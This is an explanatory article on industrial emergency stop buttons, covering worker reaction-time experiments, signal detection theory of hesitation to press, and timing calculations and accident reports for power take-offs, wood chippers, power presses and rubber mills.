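On average, the two age groups hardly differed when they had nothing else to do, but the second task slowed the older group more. Three of the nine older volunteers were about as fast as the young people, while the other six were significantly slower.

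For safety, the slow responses matter more than the averages. Fukaya considered a robot arm that moves out of control at 1 metre per second towards someone half a metre away, who would have half a second to stop it. He took the average plus three standard deviations as a cautious estimate of the response time. This was about half a second for both groups when they had no other task. With a second task, it rose to 0.56 seconds for the young group and 0.86 seconds for the older one. Fukaya preferred safety devices that would protect slower workers too. He rejected testing older workers and choosing only the fast ones, because even fast people may lose concentration during a long wait.

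He also put the stop button on the robot's arm, under the young volunteers' hands, hoping that a runaway robot would press the button against the hand and stop itself. Instead, the volunteers rested their hands on the arm, felt it move and pressed the button themselves. They were slightly faster than with a button in the other hand, but one complained that keeping an arm in the same position was tiring.

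### When people hesitate to press

Pressing an emergency stop may halt a production line, spoil the work in progress and annoy a supervisor. Helander and colleagues used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from background noise, to explain how these consequences could lead to injuries. Here, the signal is a dangerous robot movement and the noise is the robot's ordinary movement.

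Some harmless movements look alarming and some dangerous ones look ordinary, so nobody can avoid every needless stop and also catch every danger. People can only choose how strong the evidence of danger must be before they press. The theory gives the best threshold, β, as

**β = (1 − p)/p × (value of letting a safe movement continue + cost of a needless stop) / (value of stopping a dangerous movement + cost of missing one)**

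Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and the costs are positive. With a threshold of 5, a person presses the stop only when what they see is at least five times as likely during a dangerous movement as during a harmless one.

Suppose one in 1,000 movements is dangerous, and the stakes in a dangerous movement (the bottom of the fraction) are 1,000 times those in a harmless one (the top). The best threshold is then about 1. If dangerous movements look on average two standard deviations more alarming than harmless ones, a worker using this threshold will miss 16% of the dangerous movements and make about 159 needless stops per 1,000 movements.

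Production managers would not accept that many needless stops. If pressure from management makes it five times as important to the worker not to stop a harmless movement, the threshold rises to about 5. Needless stops fall to about 36 in 1,000 movements, but the worker misses 42% of the real dangers. The numbers are invented, but they show how a worker could let more dangers pass without becoming less attentive or skilled.

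People tend to adjust their threshold less than the theory recommends. Helander and colleagues represent this with the formula

**x = mβ + (1 − m)**

where x is the threshold a person actually uses. It equals β when m is 1 and stays at 1 when m is 0. With m at 0.5, the worker in the example would use a threshold of 3 and miss 33% of the dangers. Such a worker gives in less to pressure to keep the line moving, but for the same reason reacts less to instructions to press at the first doubt.

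In the model, a threshold that is too high causes people to miss dangers, and Helander and Karwan assume that the decision itself takes a constant time. In practice, a high threshold probably also causes delay. An arm that has left its path usually moves farther off course, so the evidence grows until even someone reluctant to press the stop does so, possibly too late to prevent an injury.

To test this account, researchers would have to make needless stops costly to volunteers and count the dangers the volunteers missed. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes a similar experiment, in which nine men aged 20 to 30 had to stop a robot that moved unexpectedly. The researchers varied the cost of the men's decisions and the robot's speed and contrast, and recorded how often the men failed to respond and how far the arm overran. But the cost of a needless stop in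 a laboratory is unlikely to match the cost of halting a production line.

Helander and colleagues give no field data on hesitation. Yuvin Chinniah's study of 106 serious and fatal machine accidents in Quebec, in the DGUV proceedings, provides some indirect evidence. On one printing press, a pressure-sensitive safety bar kept stopping the machine needlessly, so someone replaced its spring with a stiffer one. An operator later pressed the bar to stop the press, but not hard enough for the stiffer spring, and died after reaching into the machine. At a brickworks, dust kept triggering a light beam that stopped a machine, so someone bypassed the beam, and the machine crushed a young worker.

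In both cases, someone weakened or disabled a safety device because needless stops were a nuisance. The stiffer spring works like a higher threshold in the theory, since it takes a stronger signal to stop the machine. The wish to avoid needless stops probably also makes some workers slow to press a button, but these accidents don't show that directly.

If Helander and colleagues are right, managers can reduce hesitation by making it clear that nobody will get into trouble for a needless stop. ISO's rule that people should be able to use the emergency stop without weighing the consequences has the same aim. Better lighting and training make dangerous movements easier to tell from harmless ones, which reduces both missed dangers and needless stops.

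### From forewarned volunteers to surprised workers

Nearly everything about these experiments made the volunteers faster than a surprised worker would be. They knew that the robot would malfunction, usually within about a minute, and most of them had nothing else to do. Collins told his volunteers that the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions. He used men with no experience of industrial robots because he assumed that industrial workers, who rarely press the stop button, would be no better at it. But each volunteer pressed the button about 80 times during the experiment, so they had more recent practice than those workers would.

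The volunteers also saw far more emergencies than workers do. In the pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, the robot overran on 10 to 15% of its movements. If only one movement in 1,000 were dangerous, the best threshold would be more than 100 times as high, other things being equal. Helander and Karwan wrote that people would soon expect the dangerous movements if they came too often, so a realistic experiment would need long sessions.

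In Fukaya's preliminary experiment with the small robot, volunteers had one hand on the robot. He varied what they were doing, how long they waited and whether their other hand was already at the button.

| | Hand at the button | Hand away from the button |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do, wait of under 10 seconds | 0.39 s | 0.72 s |
| Reading a book, wait of 2 to 3 minutes | 0.61 s | 0.92 s |

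Moving the hand away from the button added about 0.3 seconds to the response time, and reading during a longer wait added another 0.2. Together they more than doubled the response time, although the volunteers still knew the robot would start and could feel it when it did.

A real worker may wait months for an emergency. Fukaya warned that people are bad at watching for an event that may never happen, and so detect far fewer such events. He noted that some inspection departments mix in faulty items to keep inspectors alert. Few factories could stage dangerous machine movements for the same purpose.

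*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) questions whether a busy robot technician would notice an unexpected movement at all. This doubt seems reasonable, since Fukaya's volunteers missed 30 to 50% of the starts while listening for them. Missed starts have no response time, so average response times leave them out.

In a more recent experiment, Hattori, Yamada and colleagues (2014) made a sharp robot tool move suddenly towards volunteers' eyes (*Characteristics and Individual Differences of Human Actions for Avoiding Harm to Eyes*). How soon the volunteers dodged depended on how far away the tool started, but not on the kind of work they were doing.

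This is compatible with Fukaya's finding that a second task slowed people down, because dodging an object coming at one's eyes takes little thought and the object is hard to overlook. Pressing a button means interrupting the work to do something that has no natural connection with the danger. A worker with room to move away may therefore have time to dodge but not to press the stop.

Surprise can also make people move involuntarily. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) uses an experiment with 29 people to estimate how often a robot will cause such movements at a given speed and distance. These movements might pull a hand out of danger, push it further in or move it away from the stop button. Volunteers who are waiting for the robot to move are less likely to be startled, so experiments on stop buttons probably include few of these movements.

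A worker who has used a machine for years may notice a strange noise or vibration that a student would miss, and people may act faster in real danger than in an experiment. But these advantages only help once the worker is paying attention to the machine.

It seems reasonable to assume that a busy worker who notices the danger and can reach the button without taking a step will take 1 to 2 seconds to respond. The lower end is close to Fukaya's 0.92 seconds, and the upper end allows for more surprise and hesitation than his experiment involved. This range is a judgement, because none of these experiments exposed people to a real emergency they weren't expecting.

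People may also leave themselves too little time by standing too close. In an experiment by Nagamachi, described by Helander and Karwan, students chose the closest position to an approaching robot arm that they considered safe. When the arm moved at 46 cm/s, the median distance was 19.5 cm, which it would cover in 0.42 seconds. At 14 cm/s, the students came within 1.3 cm, which the arm would cover in 0.09 seconds, less time than Collins's volunteers needed just to move a hand to the button. Helander and Karwan had doubts about how far the results apply outside a university laboratory.

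## Which machines leave enough time to press a stop?

A busy worker needs about 1 to 2 seconds to notice a danger and press a button within reach. A power take-off shaft or a power press can cause an injury in half a second or less. A wood chipper leaves more than 2 seconds at best, and often much less. Rubber mills usually run too fast for anyone to decide to stop them in time, so the best protection is a trip bar that the operator's body pushes involuntarily.

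Suppose a machine pulls a person in at speed v, and serious harm comes after distance d. The time to injury is then d/v. A stop prevents the injury if the response time is shorter than

**d/v − r**

where r is the run-down time converted into seconds at full speed, which is half the actual run-down time if the machine slows evenly.

### Power take-off shafts

A power take-off is a shaft that carries power from a tractor's engine to a machine behind it, such as a baler or a pump. It usually turns at 540 revolutions per minute, or 9 per second. Someone who reacted in half a second, close to the average of 0.53 seconds for forewarned volunteers with a robot, would press the stop after about 4.5 turns.

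Suppose a shaft 4 cm thick, turning 9 times a second, catches a loose sleeve. Each turn winds up 12.6 cm of cloth, or 1.13 metres a second. If the sleeve has 30 cm of slack, the shaft takes it up in 0.27 seconds and then starts to pull on the arm. The actual time is slightly shorter, because each layer of cloth makes the shaft thicker.

A better button or brake would not help much, because even a shaft that could stop instantly would have to turn at no more than about 140 revolutions per minute to leave 1 second to respond, or about 70 to leave 2 seconds. A stop may still keep the shaft from doing further damage, but preventing the injury requires a guard that keeps clothing away from the shaft.

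### Wood chippers

Workers feed a mobile wood chipper by laying branches on a feed tray and pushing them into a hopper. Hydraulic feed wheels at the back of the hopper grip the wood and pull it into a spinning disc or drum with knives. *Occupational fatal injuries associated with mobile hand-fed wood chippers* (Zhu and Gelberg, 2018) reports that the wheels pull at 1.5 to 2 feet (46 to 61 cm) per second. If a branch snags a worker's glove or sleeve, the wheels pull the worker toward the knives at the same speed.

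American standards require wood chippers to have a control bar that stops and reverses the feed wheels. Some chippers also have "last chance cables" inside the hopper, which reverse the wheels when someone pulls them. *A 23-Year-Old Worker Pulled into a Wood Chipper on His First Day*, a report by New York State's fatality investigators (NY FACE), gives the dimensions of one such machine. The end of the feed tray is 168 cm from the feed wheels, the mouth of the hopper about 91 cm, and the cables 46 cm. The control bar runs across the top and down the sides of the hopper.

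At 2 feet per second, a worker who starts at the end of the tray reaches the mouth of the hopper after 1.25 seconds, the cables after 2 seconds and the wheels after 2.75 seconds. A worker who responds within a second could hit the bar, but one who needs 2 seconds would already be level with the cables and have 0.75 seconds left to find and pull them.

The 2.75 seconds is generous because it assumes the worker is standing at the far end of the tray. A worker whose glove snags usually has that hand well forward of the body, and workers also lean into the hopper to push in twigs. Seven of the victims in Zhu and Gelberg's study were standing on the tray and kicking the wood in. Someone being dragged head first by a branch may also be unable to lift an arm to the bar.

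Zhu and Gelberg found 113 deaths connected with chippers in the United States between 1982 and 2016. In 41 of them, the machine caught the victim, nearly always by pulling the person in along with branches. (The share was much higher, 78%, among the 39 deaths that OSHA counted from 1996 to 2005. Zhu and Gelberg also included people who died in other ways during chipper work, for instance under a falling tree limb.)

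Co-workers were present in 30 of the 41 cases, but only nine of those 30 are known to have had a witness. In seven cases a co-worker reversed the feed wheels, each time too late to save the victim. Because the study covers only deaths, it leaves out anyone who was saved by reversing the wheels. The cases do show that a co-worker who is looking away is of little help. In the New York case, the employer saw the new worker standing beside the chipper, and less than a minute later heard it make a strange noise. By then only the man's feet were visible. The manufacturer examined the chipper and found no defect that might have contributed to the death.

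After an earlier death, NIOSH, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, suggested that an extra person near the chipper might have been able to operate the control bar. Zhu and Gelberg consider supervision and nearby co-workers too unreliable as the only protection, and the timing supports them. An extra person could help only by standing at the bar and doing nothing but watching the feeder. Someone three metres away would need most of the 2.75 seconds to reach the bar.

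Zhu and Gelberg want chippers that stop the feed automatically. Inventors have patented several such systems, including a detector that reverses the wheels when it senses a metal chip the worker wears. Some of these patents were more than 20 years old when the study appeared.

### Power presses

A power press cuts or shapes a workpiece by driving a ram down onto a die. If the machine makes 60 strokes a minute without pausing, the ram takes about half a second to come down. An operator whose hand is in the die when the ram starts has no realistic chance of pressing an emergency stop in time.

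Engineers therefore leave the operator's response out of the calculation. On many presses, the operator has to hold down two palm buttons, one with each hand, to keep the ram moving. Letting go of either disengages the clutch and applies the brake. The remaining danger is an after-reach, in which the operator lets go and reaches into the die before the ram has stopped. This typically happens when the operator sees that the workpiece is crooked and instinctively tries to straighten it.

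To protect against after-reach, the buttons must be far enough away that the press stops before the hand arrives. The usual formula is

**D = S × T**

where D is the minimum distance from the buttons to the die, S is an assumed hand speed of 1.6 metres per second, and T is the time the ram takes to stop. On presses that cannot stop partway, T is the time the ram takes to finish coming down. Designers also need a hand speed to decide how far from the die to put a light curtain.

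If the ram stops in 0.2 seconds, the buttons must be at least 32 cm from the die. If the press had no automatic stop and the operator had to notice the mistake and press an emergency stop within 1 second, the hand would have to start 1.9 metres away, which is too far to load the press.

The formula protects only people whose hands move no faster than 1.6 metres per second. Moving faster helps a person reach an emergency stop sooner, but here it can put them outside the formula's protection. The figure goes back to experiments that Lobl published in Berlin in 1935. NIOSH began to test it in the 1980s on a simulated press that couldn't hurt anyone.

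In *Investigation of the after-reach hazard in two-hand controlled power press operations*, Pizatella, Etherton and colleagues (1983) tested eight male NIOSH employees who had never operated a press. The men loaded wooden blocks and pressed both buttons. At random, a puff of air knocked the block out of place, and they had to reach in quickly and reposition it. Their hands moved at an average of 1.32 metres per second from buttons at about head height and 0.94 metres per second from buttons at waist height, where the hand first had to clear the edge of the press.

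The timer for those averages started when the men pressed the buttons, so it included the time they took to notice the displaced block, and their hands moved faster than the averages suggest. They took roughly 0.6 seconds on average to notice the block and get a hand to the die. A ram that comes down in half a second would already have closed, but a slower one might still be closing. A slower press can therefore be more dangerous in an after-reach accident if it cannot stop partway.

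A later NIOSH study by Pizatella and Moll tested 60 machine operators, nearly all of them press operators. Jensen and Stobbe (2016) report in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* that 40% of the operators could reach faster than 1.6 metres per second. The twelve men in their twenties were the fastest group, averaging 2.18 metres per second from the upper buttons and 2.09 from the lower ones. At 2.18 metres per second, an operator's hand would cover the 32 cm in the example in 0.15 seconds and arrive while the ram was still moving. Protecting that operator would require a distance of 44 cm.

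Jensen and Stobbe, of Montana Tech and the University of Arizona, also describe an experiment from Jensen's doctoral research in the 1980s. Nine male engineering students moved their hands at an average of 1.59 metres per second from the upper buttons and 2.24 from the lower ones. Five students exceeded 1.6 metres per second from the upper buttons, and eight did from the lower ones.

The NIOSH operators as a group were faster from the upper buttons, while the students were faster from the lower ones. Jensen and Stobbe trust the larger study more, which seems right, since nine students are too few to settle the question. Both studies used only each person's fastest reach out of four, so they measure how fast people can reach, not how fast they usually do. That is appropriate for a safety distance, because a person can lose a finger in a single fast reach.

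Jensen and Stobbe also found that the students' average speed rose with distance, probably because the hand spent more of a longer reach near its top speed. Doubling the distance therefore gives the press less than twice as much time to stop. They recommend replacing the single hand speed with a formula that accounts for distance, button position and differences between people. The 40% figure is not an injury rate, because many presses have more than the minimum distance and most strokes involve no after-reach. But operators who do reach in have less protection than the single-speed formula implies.

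### Rubber mills and calenders

A rubber mill has two heavy rolls side by side that turn towards each other and knead the rubber between them. A calender, whose rolls are often stacked, presses rubber into sheets or onto fabric. On both machines, the main danger is the bite, the line where the rolls meet, which can draw in a hand and then the arm.

The US rule for these machines is 29 CFR 1910.216, *Mills and calenders in the rubber and plastics industries* (eCFR). It requires a trip control at the front and back of each mill, unless fixed parts of the installation keep people from reaching the bite. The employer may choose a rod, a cable, or a bar that the operator's body presses. The rule also limits how far the rolls may turn after someone trips the control.

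For mills, the limit is 1½% of the speed of the roll's surface. The wording is confusing, because it gives the distance in inches and the speed in feet per minute, so one could conclude that a mill running at 100 feet per minute must stop within 1.5 inches. When a machinery company asked about this, OSHA (1975) worked through the example:

**100 feet per minute × 1.5% = 1.5 feet = 18 inches (46 cm).**

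The limit therefore equals the distance the roll covers at full speed in 0.9 seconds (1.5% of a minute). This time is r in the formula above, and it is the same at every speed. A roll that slowed evenly would take up to 1.8 seconds to stop. Calenders have a limit of 1¾%, so their r is 1.05 seconds.

At 150 feet per minute, a calender may turn another 31.5 inches (80 cm) after someone trips the control, which is about the length of an arm. At 250 feet per minute, it may turn another 52.5 inches (133 cm).

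The limits were based on what brakes could do. The committee for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Safety Code for Rubber Mills and Calenders* (1927) ran many tests and asked for the quickest stop that would not seriously jar or break the machinery. It valued quick stopping because this "limits the injury" once the rolls have caught someone, a more modest aim than preventing the injury.

The 1927 code was stricter than the current rule for some fast mills. It required a mill with its own motor and rolls 22 inches (56 cm) across to stop within 15 inches at any speed. The current rule allows such a mill 25.2 inches at 140 feet per minute, and is stricter than the 1927 code only below about 83 feet per minute.

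On a roll of that size, the surface travels about 17 inches (44 cm) from the top of the roll to the bite. At 100 feet per minute, this takes 0.86 seconds, but the surface may travel 18 inches before the mill stops. If rubber sticks to an operator's glove at the top of the roll, even an instant pull on the cable might not save the fingers. If the roll catches the glove halfway down the front, the hand reaches the bite in 1.73 seconds. Stopping may take 0.9 seconds of that, which would leave the operator 0.83 seconds to respond.

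Many mills stop sooner than the law requires, and rubber between the rolls slows them further, as the 1927 committee noted. Inspectors therefore measure stopping distance with the rolls empty. But accidents also happen on nearly empty mills. *Rubber Mill Incidents* (2024), a United Steelworkers union alert based on preliminary information, describes two operators who were caught in the rolls while starting a new band of rubber on an empty mill. In one case someone pulled the safety rope, but the operator still lost a hand and part of the forearm. That mill had a poor stopping distance and no body bars.

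### How a body bar saves time

A body bar works better because of its position. The Rubber Manufacturers Association's *Safety Specifications for Mills and Calenders in the Rubber Industry* (2017) puts it about 40 inches (102 cm) above the floor and 20 inches (51 cm) in front of the roll. The installer works out how close a hand can get to the bite without being drawn in while the roll is stopping. The bar has to be far enough out that operators cannot reach that point without pressing it. A push of about 40 pounds (18 kg) stops the mill.

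The bar therefore trips before the roll has caught anything, and the operator needs no time to notice or decide. The danger point moves outwards as speed rises, so faster mills need more room. On the 22-inch roll, the danger point is just past the top at 100 feet per minute and about 7 inches further down the front at 140.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Mill Safety* cites a 1973 conclusion by the National Joint Industrial Council for the Rubber Manufacturing Industry that devices depending on the operator's action do not effectively prevent mill accidents. *Mill Safety* considers the body bar the only widely accepted device that is effective. But it warns that tall operators on low mills tend to work too close to the bite, which leaves the bar little time to work. The bar can also become a hazard if operators have to pull sticky rubber off the roll, and conveyors above a mill often leave no room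 for a bar.

People also disable the bars. On the second mill in the union's alert, someone had cut the front bar in half and removed its switch years before the operator lost both hands.

A trip wire that a co-worker has to pull is a weaker safeguard. OSHA's *Employee's arm amputated when caught in roller* describes a 1995 accident in which a new employee touched the rubber on a mill running at 140 feet per minute, and the rolls drew his hand in. The co-worker training him hit the trip wire, but the new employee's arm was amputated between the wrist and the elbow. Even if the co-worker had acted instantly, a mill that met the legal limit on stopping distance could have turned another 25 inches (64 cm), more than the length of a hand and forearm. Stopping the mill may well have saved the rest of the arm. The mill also had a "belly bar" across the front, but it's unclear from OSHA's summary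 whether the bar was connected to the brake.

No one appears to have published a count of mill injuries before and after factories fitted body bars. When someone asked for accident data on rubber mills and their safety devices, OSHA (1992) sent a general bulletin on injuries by industry. The ILO Encyclopaedia credits a group of measures, including body bars, better brakes and mechanical loading, with greatly reducing workers' exposure to the bite, but gives no figures. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, attributed 28% of major injuries in rubber manufacturing in 2009–10 to contact with moving machinery, but that figure covers all the industry's machines, so it can't show whether the bars work. The argument for body bars is based on geometry and timing. It is convincing for a bar in the right place with a good brake, but it doesn't show how many injuries the bars have prevented.

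### When a heavy part keeps turning

Even a prompt press may do little if the dangerous part is heavy and fast. The time a rotor takes to stop is

**t = Iω/τ**

where ω is its speed of rotation, τ is the braking torque, and I is its moment of inertia, which depends on its mass and how far that mass is from the axis. For a solid disc, I is half the mass times the square of the radius. A disc twice as wide but of the same mass therefore takes four times as long to stop with the same brake.

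Zhu and Gelberg report that a chipper's disc may take several minutes to stop. In an example with an invented mass, radius and torques, a 100 kg disc with a radius of 40 cm is turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute. If only 5 newton-metres of friction slow it down, it will turn for just over four minutes after someone cuts the power. A brake of 500 newton-metres would stop it in 2.5 seconds, but it would still make about 31 turns in that time.

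This is why chippers' emergency controls act on the feed wheels. The wheels turn much more slowly than the disc, and once they stop or reverse, they no longer pull the worker towards the knives. These controls don't protect anyone who opens the hood over the disc. In 15 of the 113 deaths, flying objects hit workers who were troubleshooting a chipper or clearing a jam, often because the knives were still turning and struck the hood. A chipper should have an interlock that keeps the hood shut until the disc has stopped, but workers should still check that it has stopped before they open the hood.

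Brakes also get worse with use. The Rubber Manufacturers Association recommends measuring the stopping distance of mills and calenders every week, and shutting down any that exceed the limit until they are repaired. If r rises from 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, the operator has half a second less to press the stop. On some mills, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the emergency stop doesn't work if the operator has already pressed the ordinary stop button. An operator who presses the ordinary button first because it is nearer may then have to wait for the rolls to run down without the emergency brake.

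### The machines compared

The table applies the same calculation to each machine. The calculation assumes that the machine runs at constant speed until someone presses the stop and then slows at a constant rate, and that the injury occurs when the person reaches the dangerous point.

| Machine and event | Time to injury | Run-down (r) | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power take-off at 540 rpm: a 4 cm shaft catches a sleeve with 30 cm of slack; instant stop | 0.3 s | 0 | 0.3 s |
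| Press at 60 strokes a minute: hand in the die as the ram starts down; ram stops in 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Chipper at 2 ft/s: worker starts 168 cm from the feed wheels; wheels stop in 0.2 s | 2.8 s | 0.1 s | 2.7 s |
| Same chipper: hand starts 46 cm from the feed wheels | 0.8 s | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Calender at 100 ft/min: hand caught 30 cm from the bite; longest legal run-down | 0.6 s | 1.1 s | none |
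| Mill at 100 ft/min: hand caught at the top of a 56 cm roll; longest legal run-down | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | none |
| Same mill: hand caught halfway down the front of the roll | 1.7 s | 0.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Same mill at 30 ft/min: hand caught at the top of the roll | 2.9 s | 0.9 s | 2.0 s |

The assumed figures are the sleeve's slack, the shaft's thickness, the press speed, the size of the mill roll, the distance to the calender's bite, and the stopping times of the press and feed wheels. The others come from the sources above. With a response time of 1 to 2 seconds, a manual stop could prevent the injury only in the first chipper case and, barely, on the slow mill. Moderately different assumptions would not change the result in the other cases, except that a quick operator or a good brake might save the hand on the front of the fast mill.

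Whether an operator has time to press a stop depends mostly on the machine's speed and the distance between the hand and the bite. On the mill, where that distance is 44 cm, a person who needs 2 seconds to respond is safe up to about 15 cm per second. Doubling the distance doubles that speed, while cutting the response time to 1 second raises it to 23 cm per second and a brake twice as good raises it only to 18. Small laboratory mills leave little time because their rolls are so narrow that the operator's hands are always near the bite. For these mills, the Rubber Manufacturers Association recommends a barrier that trips the stop.

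A low speed does not help if nobody can work the stop. NIOSH's *Mill Operator Dies From Injuries Received After His Upper Torso Was Caught* describes a death on a laminating machine whose rollers moved material at 30 feet (9 metres) per minute. At that speed, the rollers would take about 4 seconds to draw in 60 cm of arm, long enough for a person to pull a nearby cable and have a good chance of limiting the injury to the hand or forearm. But the operator was working underneath the rollers. He couldn't reach one of the two trip cables from there, and the other didn't work.

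A machine's inertia matters less when a person is moving slowly towards the danger than when they are already touching a fast, heavy part. In the second case, the machine injures them while it is slowing down, however quickly someone presses the button.

On a fast machine, people can have enough time to press a stop only if they get some warning before contact. If a chipper's feed wheels start to pull on a branch that has hooked a worker's sleeve, the worker has most of the 2.75 seconds left if they notice the tug while still at the end of the tray, but at most 1.5 seconds if they notice only when their hand is inside the hopper. Press operators get hardly any warning, because they create the danger themselves by reaching for the workpiece and are looking at it as they reach.

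## In real accidents, who could reach the stop and what did pressing it achieve?

Accident investigators often record where the emergency stop was, who pressed it and how the victim got free. In many US and British cases, a co-worker heard a shout and stopped the machine after it had injured someone. Stopping the machine could still keep it from drawing the person in further, but did not free them.

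These cases can't show how often stops work, because investigators rarely hear about people who pressed the button in time. Many of the US reports come from the Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme, in which NIOSH and its state partners investigate selected deaths at work.

No one appears to have sorted accident reports by what happened to the emergency stop. The closest attempt is an analysis of 592 OSHA fatality investigations, cited by Parker (2017) in *Machine Guarding*, in which researchers looked for attempts to lock out the machine. In 26% of cases, they couldn't tell whether anyone had tried. A similar study of emergency stops might have even more gaps, because inspectors have less reason to ask who pressed the stop than whether an employer followed the lockout rules.

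### When the stop was near the victim

In 2005, a temporary worker at an Oklahoma tyre factory died in a machine whose emergency stop was within reach of his free hand. According to NIOSH's *A Temporary Production Worker Died When He Was Caught*, the machine separated tread rubber from its liner and wound the liner onto a spool. To start the winding, an operator was supposed to hold the liner against the spool with the right hand and use the left to press a "jog" button, which turned the spool only while held down. The worker had instead switched to automatic mode, in which the spool turned about 34 times a minute. The spool caught his right hand and pulled him in.

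Nobody saw the accident, and a cleaner found him up to 95 minutes later, so it's unclear whether he tried to press the stop. He may not have had time. Assuming the spool was 30 cm across, its surface moved at 53 cm per second and could have drawn in 60 cm of arm in 1.1 seconds. The jog button would probably have protected him better than the emergency stop, because he would only have had to let go of it to stop the machine.

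A stop close to the machine may still be out of reach for someone with a trapped arm. Durante (2019), in *Tools and Biomechanical Modeling Use in Legal Disputes*, describes an Italian court case about a yarn production line. Two motorised rollers in front of an oven had caught a worker's right forearm. She sought compensation, and the company blamed her for the accident.

The line's rollers stopped if someone moved either a hinged guide beside them or a set of guide plates about 75 cm away. A court-appointed expert found that the line complied with the law and that the worker was largely responsible because she had not moved the guide promptly.

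A consultant for the worker then built a three-dimensional computer model of the line and added a dummy of her height, 1.60 metres. He used her medical records and other evidence to place the dummy in the position in which the rollers had trapped her. Her trapped arm was holding the guide against the lower roller, so she couldn't raise it. The angle of her right elbow also kept her shoulder and trunk from turning. The guide plates were 1.1 metres from her left shoulder, and her left arm was only 70.5 cm long, including the hand, so she could not have reached them.

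The model came from one side's consultant, who estimated her arm length from standard body proportions. But even an arm 10% longer would have fallen 32 cm short. A bigger limitation is that the model covers only her final position. She might have been able to reach one of the devices before the rollers drew in her forearm, though she probably had very little time. According to Durante, the court based its decision on this kind of evidence.

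The consultant also argued that neither device was an emergency stop, that both were there to control production, and that the worker had no duty to use them in an emergency. His measurements show why designers should not judge reach by the distance from the danger point to the control. The plates were only 75 cm from the rollers, but whether the worker could reach them depended on their distance from the worker's free shoulder. NIOSH does not give the distance from shoulder to control for the Oklahoma machine.

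Workers can also press the wrong control. In OSHA's *Employee's fingers amputated in die machine*, a man put his right hand through a die to free some material. With his left, he tried to press the emergency stop so that the machine couldn't start. He pressed the jog button instead, and the machine cut off four of his fingers. ISO says an emergency stop is not for preventing unexpected starts, which is how he was trying to use it.

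An ordinary stop button can also give false reassurance. OSHA's *Employee's arm fractured in mesh making machine* describes a winder whose stop button stopped it only briefly, after which it restarted by itself if the pump was still on. A helper pressed the button because the mesh was winding crookedly, just as the operator, 31 feet (9.4 metres) away, stopped the whole machine because of a different problem. The helper wrongly assumed that the operator had seen what he was doing. ISO's rule would prevent this kind of restart after an emergency stop, because it requires the machine to stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the control.

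### When a co-worker pressed the stop

A co-worker may press the stop quickly but still too late to save the victim. NIOSH's *Factory Worker Caught in Overhead Conveyor While Hanging Transformers* describes a man who died in Kentucky in 1998, on his first day in a new job. He was 6 feet 7 inches (2.01 metres) tall and was standing on a raised platform to hang metal canisters on an overhead chain conveyor. His head got caught where the chain met a wheel. A supervisor heard him call out and ran to press the emergency stop on the wall behind the platform. An ambulance came in less than two minutes, but the man died that evening.

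A better emergency stop would probably not have saved him. The button worked, it was nearby and someone pressed it promptly. But the supervisor learned of the danger only when the man called out, and by then the conveyor had caught his head. The company fitted a guard around the wheel the next day and later moved the work platform away from it. Either measure could have prevented the accident without anyone having to react.

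A co-worker's use of the stop did more good in an accident that OSHA describes at a company called Nam Pac. Two employees were feeding material into a punch press when the rollers drew in one employee's hand. He had no stop control within reach, and the rollers kept pulling until his co-worker ran to the control console and stopped them. This was too late to prevent the injury but probably kept the rollers from drawing in more of the arm. The company later installed an emergency stop at each feeding position, which would let a trapped worker stop the rollers without waiting for a co-worker.

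In a Wisconsin accident, the emergency stop alone could not relieve the pressure in a hydraulic beam that had pinned a man. NIOSH's *Machinist is Pinned Between Parts of Metal Materials Handling Equipment* reports that a supervisor heard a call for help, saw the man, and tried to retract the beam from the control panel, but it didn't move. The supervisor then pressed the emergency stop and cut the hydraulic line, which let the beam retract. The man died. Stopping a hydraulic machine can leave fluid under pressure in its cylinders, so a part that has stopped moving may continue to crush someone.

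Would-be rescuers can also mistake another control for the emergency stop. NIOSH's *Experienced Journeyman Machinist Killed While Operating an Engine Lathe* (2014) describes an Oregon accident in which a turning workpiece caught a 69-year-old machinist's sleeve. A co-worker rushed over and instinctively pushed a red button, but it was not an emergency stop and the lathe kept turning. The machinist died, and the co-worker was also hurt. ISO requires emergency stops to be red, which helps people find them quickly but can mislead a rescuer if the machine has other red buttons.

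### Missing, broken and distant stops

Stopping a conveyor at a Massachusetts scrapyard in 1994 took three people. NIOSH's *Massachusetts Laborer Dies When Caught in Conveyor Machinery at Scrap Metal Business* describes how a labourer was working alone on a platform about 25 feet (7.6 metres) above the ground when the belt and a pulley caught his left arm. A co-worker eventually heard him above the noise and climbed up to him, but didn't know how to stop the conveyor and couldn't understand the victim's instructions because they spoke different languages.

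No emergency stop was within reach. A co-worker fetched a second man, who ran about 100 yards (91 metres) to the machine operator's booth, and the operator shut down the conveyor. At 4 metres per second, the run alone would have taken 23 seconds. By the time the fire department arrived, the conveyor had nearly torn off the injured man's arm. He died about an hour and a half after the call for help.

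With a stop within reach, the victim might have turned off the conveyor himself, because he was conscious and knew how. If not, he could have pointed to the button, which would have avoided the language problem. But the button would have had to work, and an emergency stop elsewhere on the site was missing its red button.

*Spartan Promenade Tiles Limited fined* (2020), a summary of an HSE prosecution, describes an accident in which a conveyor's tail drum, the roller at its loading end, caught an employee's glove and pulled in his arm. Someone had removed the guard, and the emergency stop in the building didn't work, so a colleague had to run to another building and ask the operator at the control panel to turn the machine off. The conveyor broke the employee's arm in three places and crushed his forearm.

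An accident in 2025 shows how much time a person may have to press an emergency stop after a machine catches them. According to HSE's *Manufacturer fined after worker suffers life-changing injuries in conveyor incident*, an engineer on a night shift at an animal-feed factory put his arm through a hole in a conveyor's casing to clear material, and the conveyor pulled his arm in. There was no emergency stop in the area and nobody nearby, so he waved at a security camera, but no one came. He freed himself after 40 seconds, with a fractured arm and much of the skin torn from his hand and forearm.

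He was able to wave, so he could move his other arm. With a button within reach, pressed after 2 seconds, the conveyor would have pulled at his arm for about 38 fewer seconds, not counting the time it takes to run down. It is uncertain how much this would have reduced the injury, because the conveyor may have done most of the damage in the first second or two. His case also shows that a stop only a colleague can reach does not help a lone worker. *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries Involving Fishing Vessel Winches* likewise lists working alone as a contributing factor.

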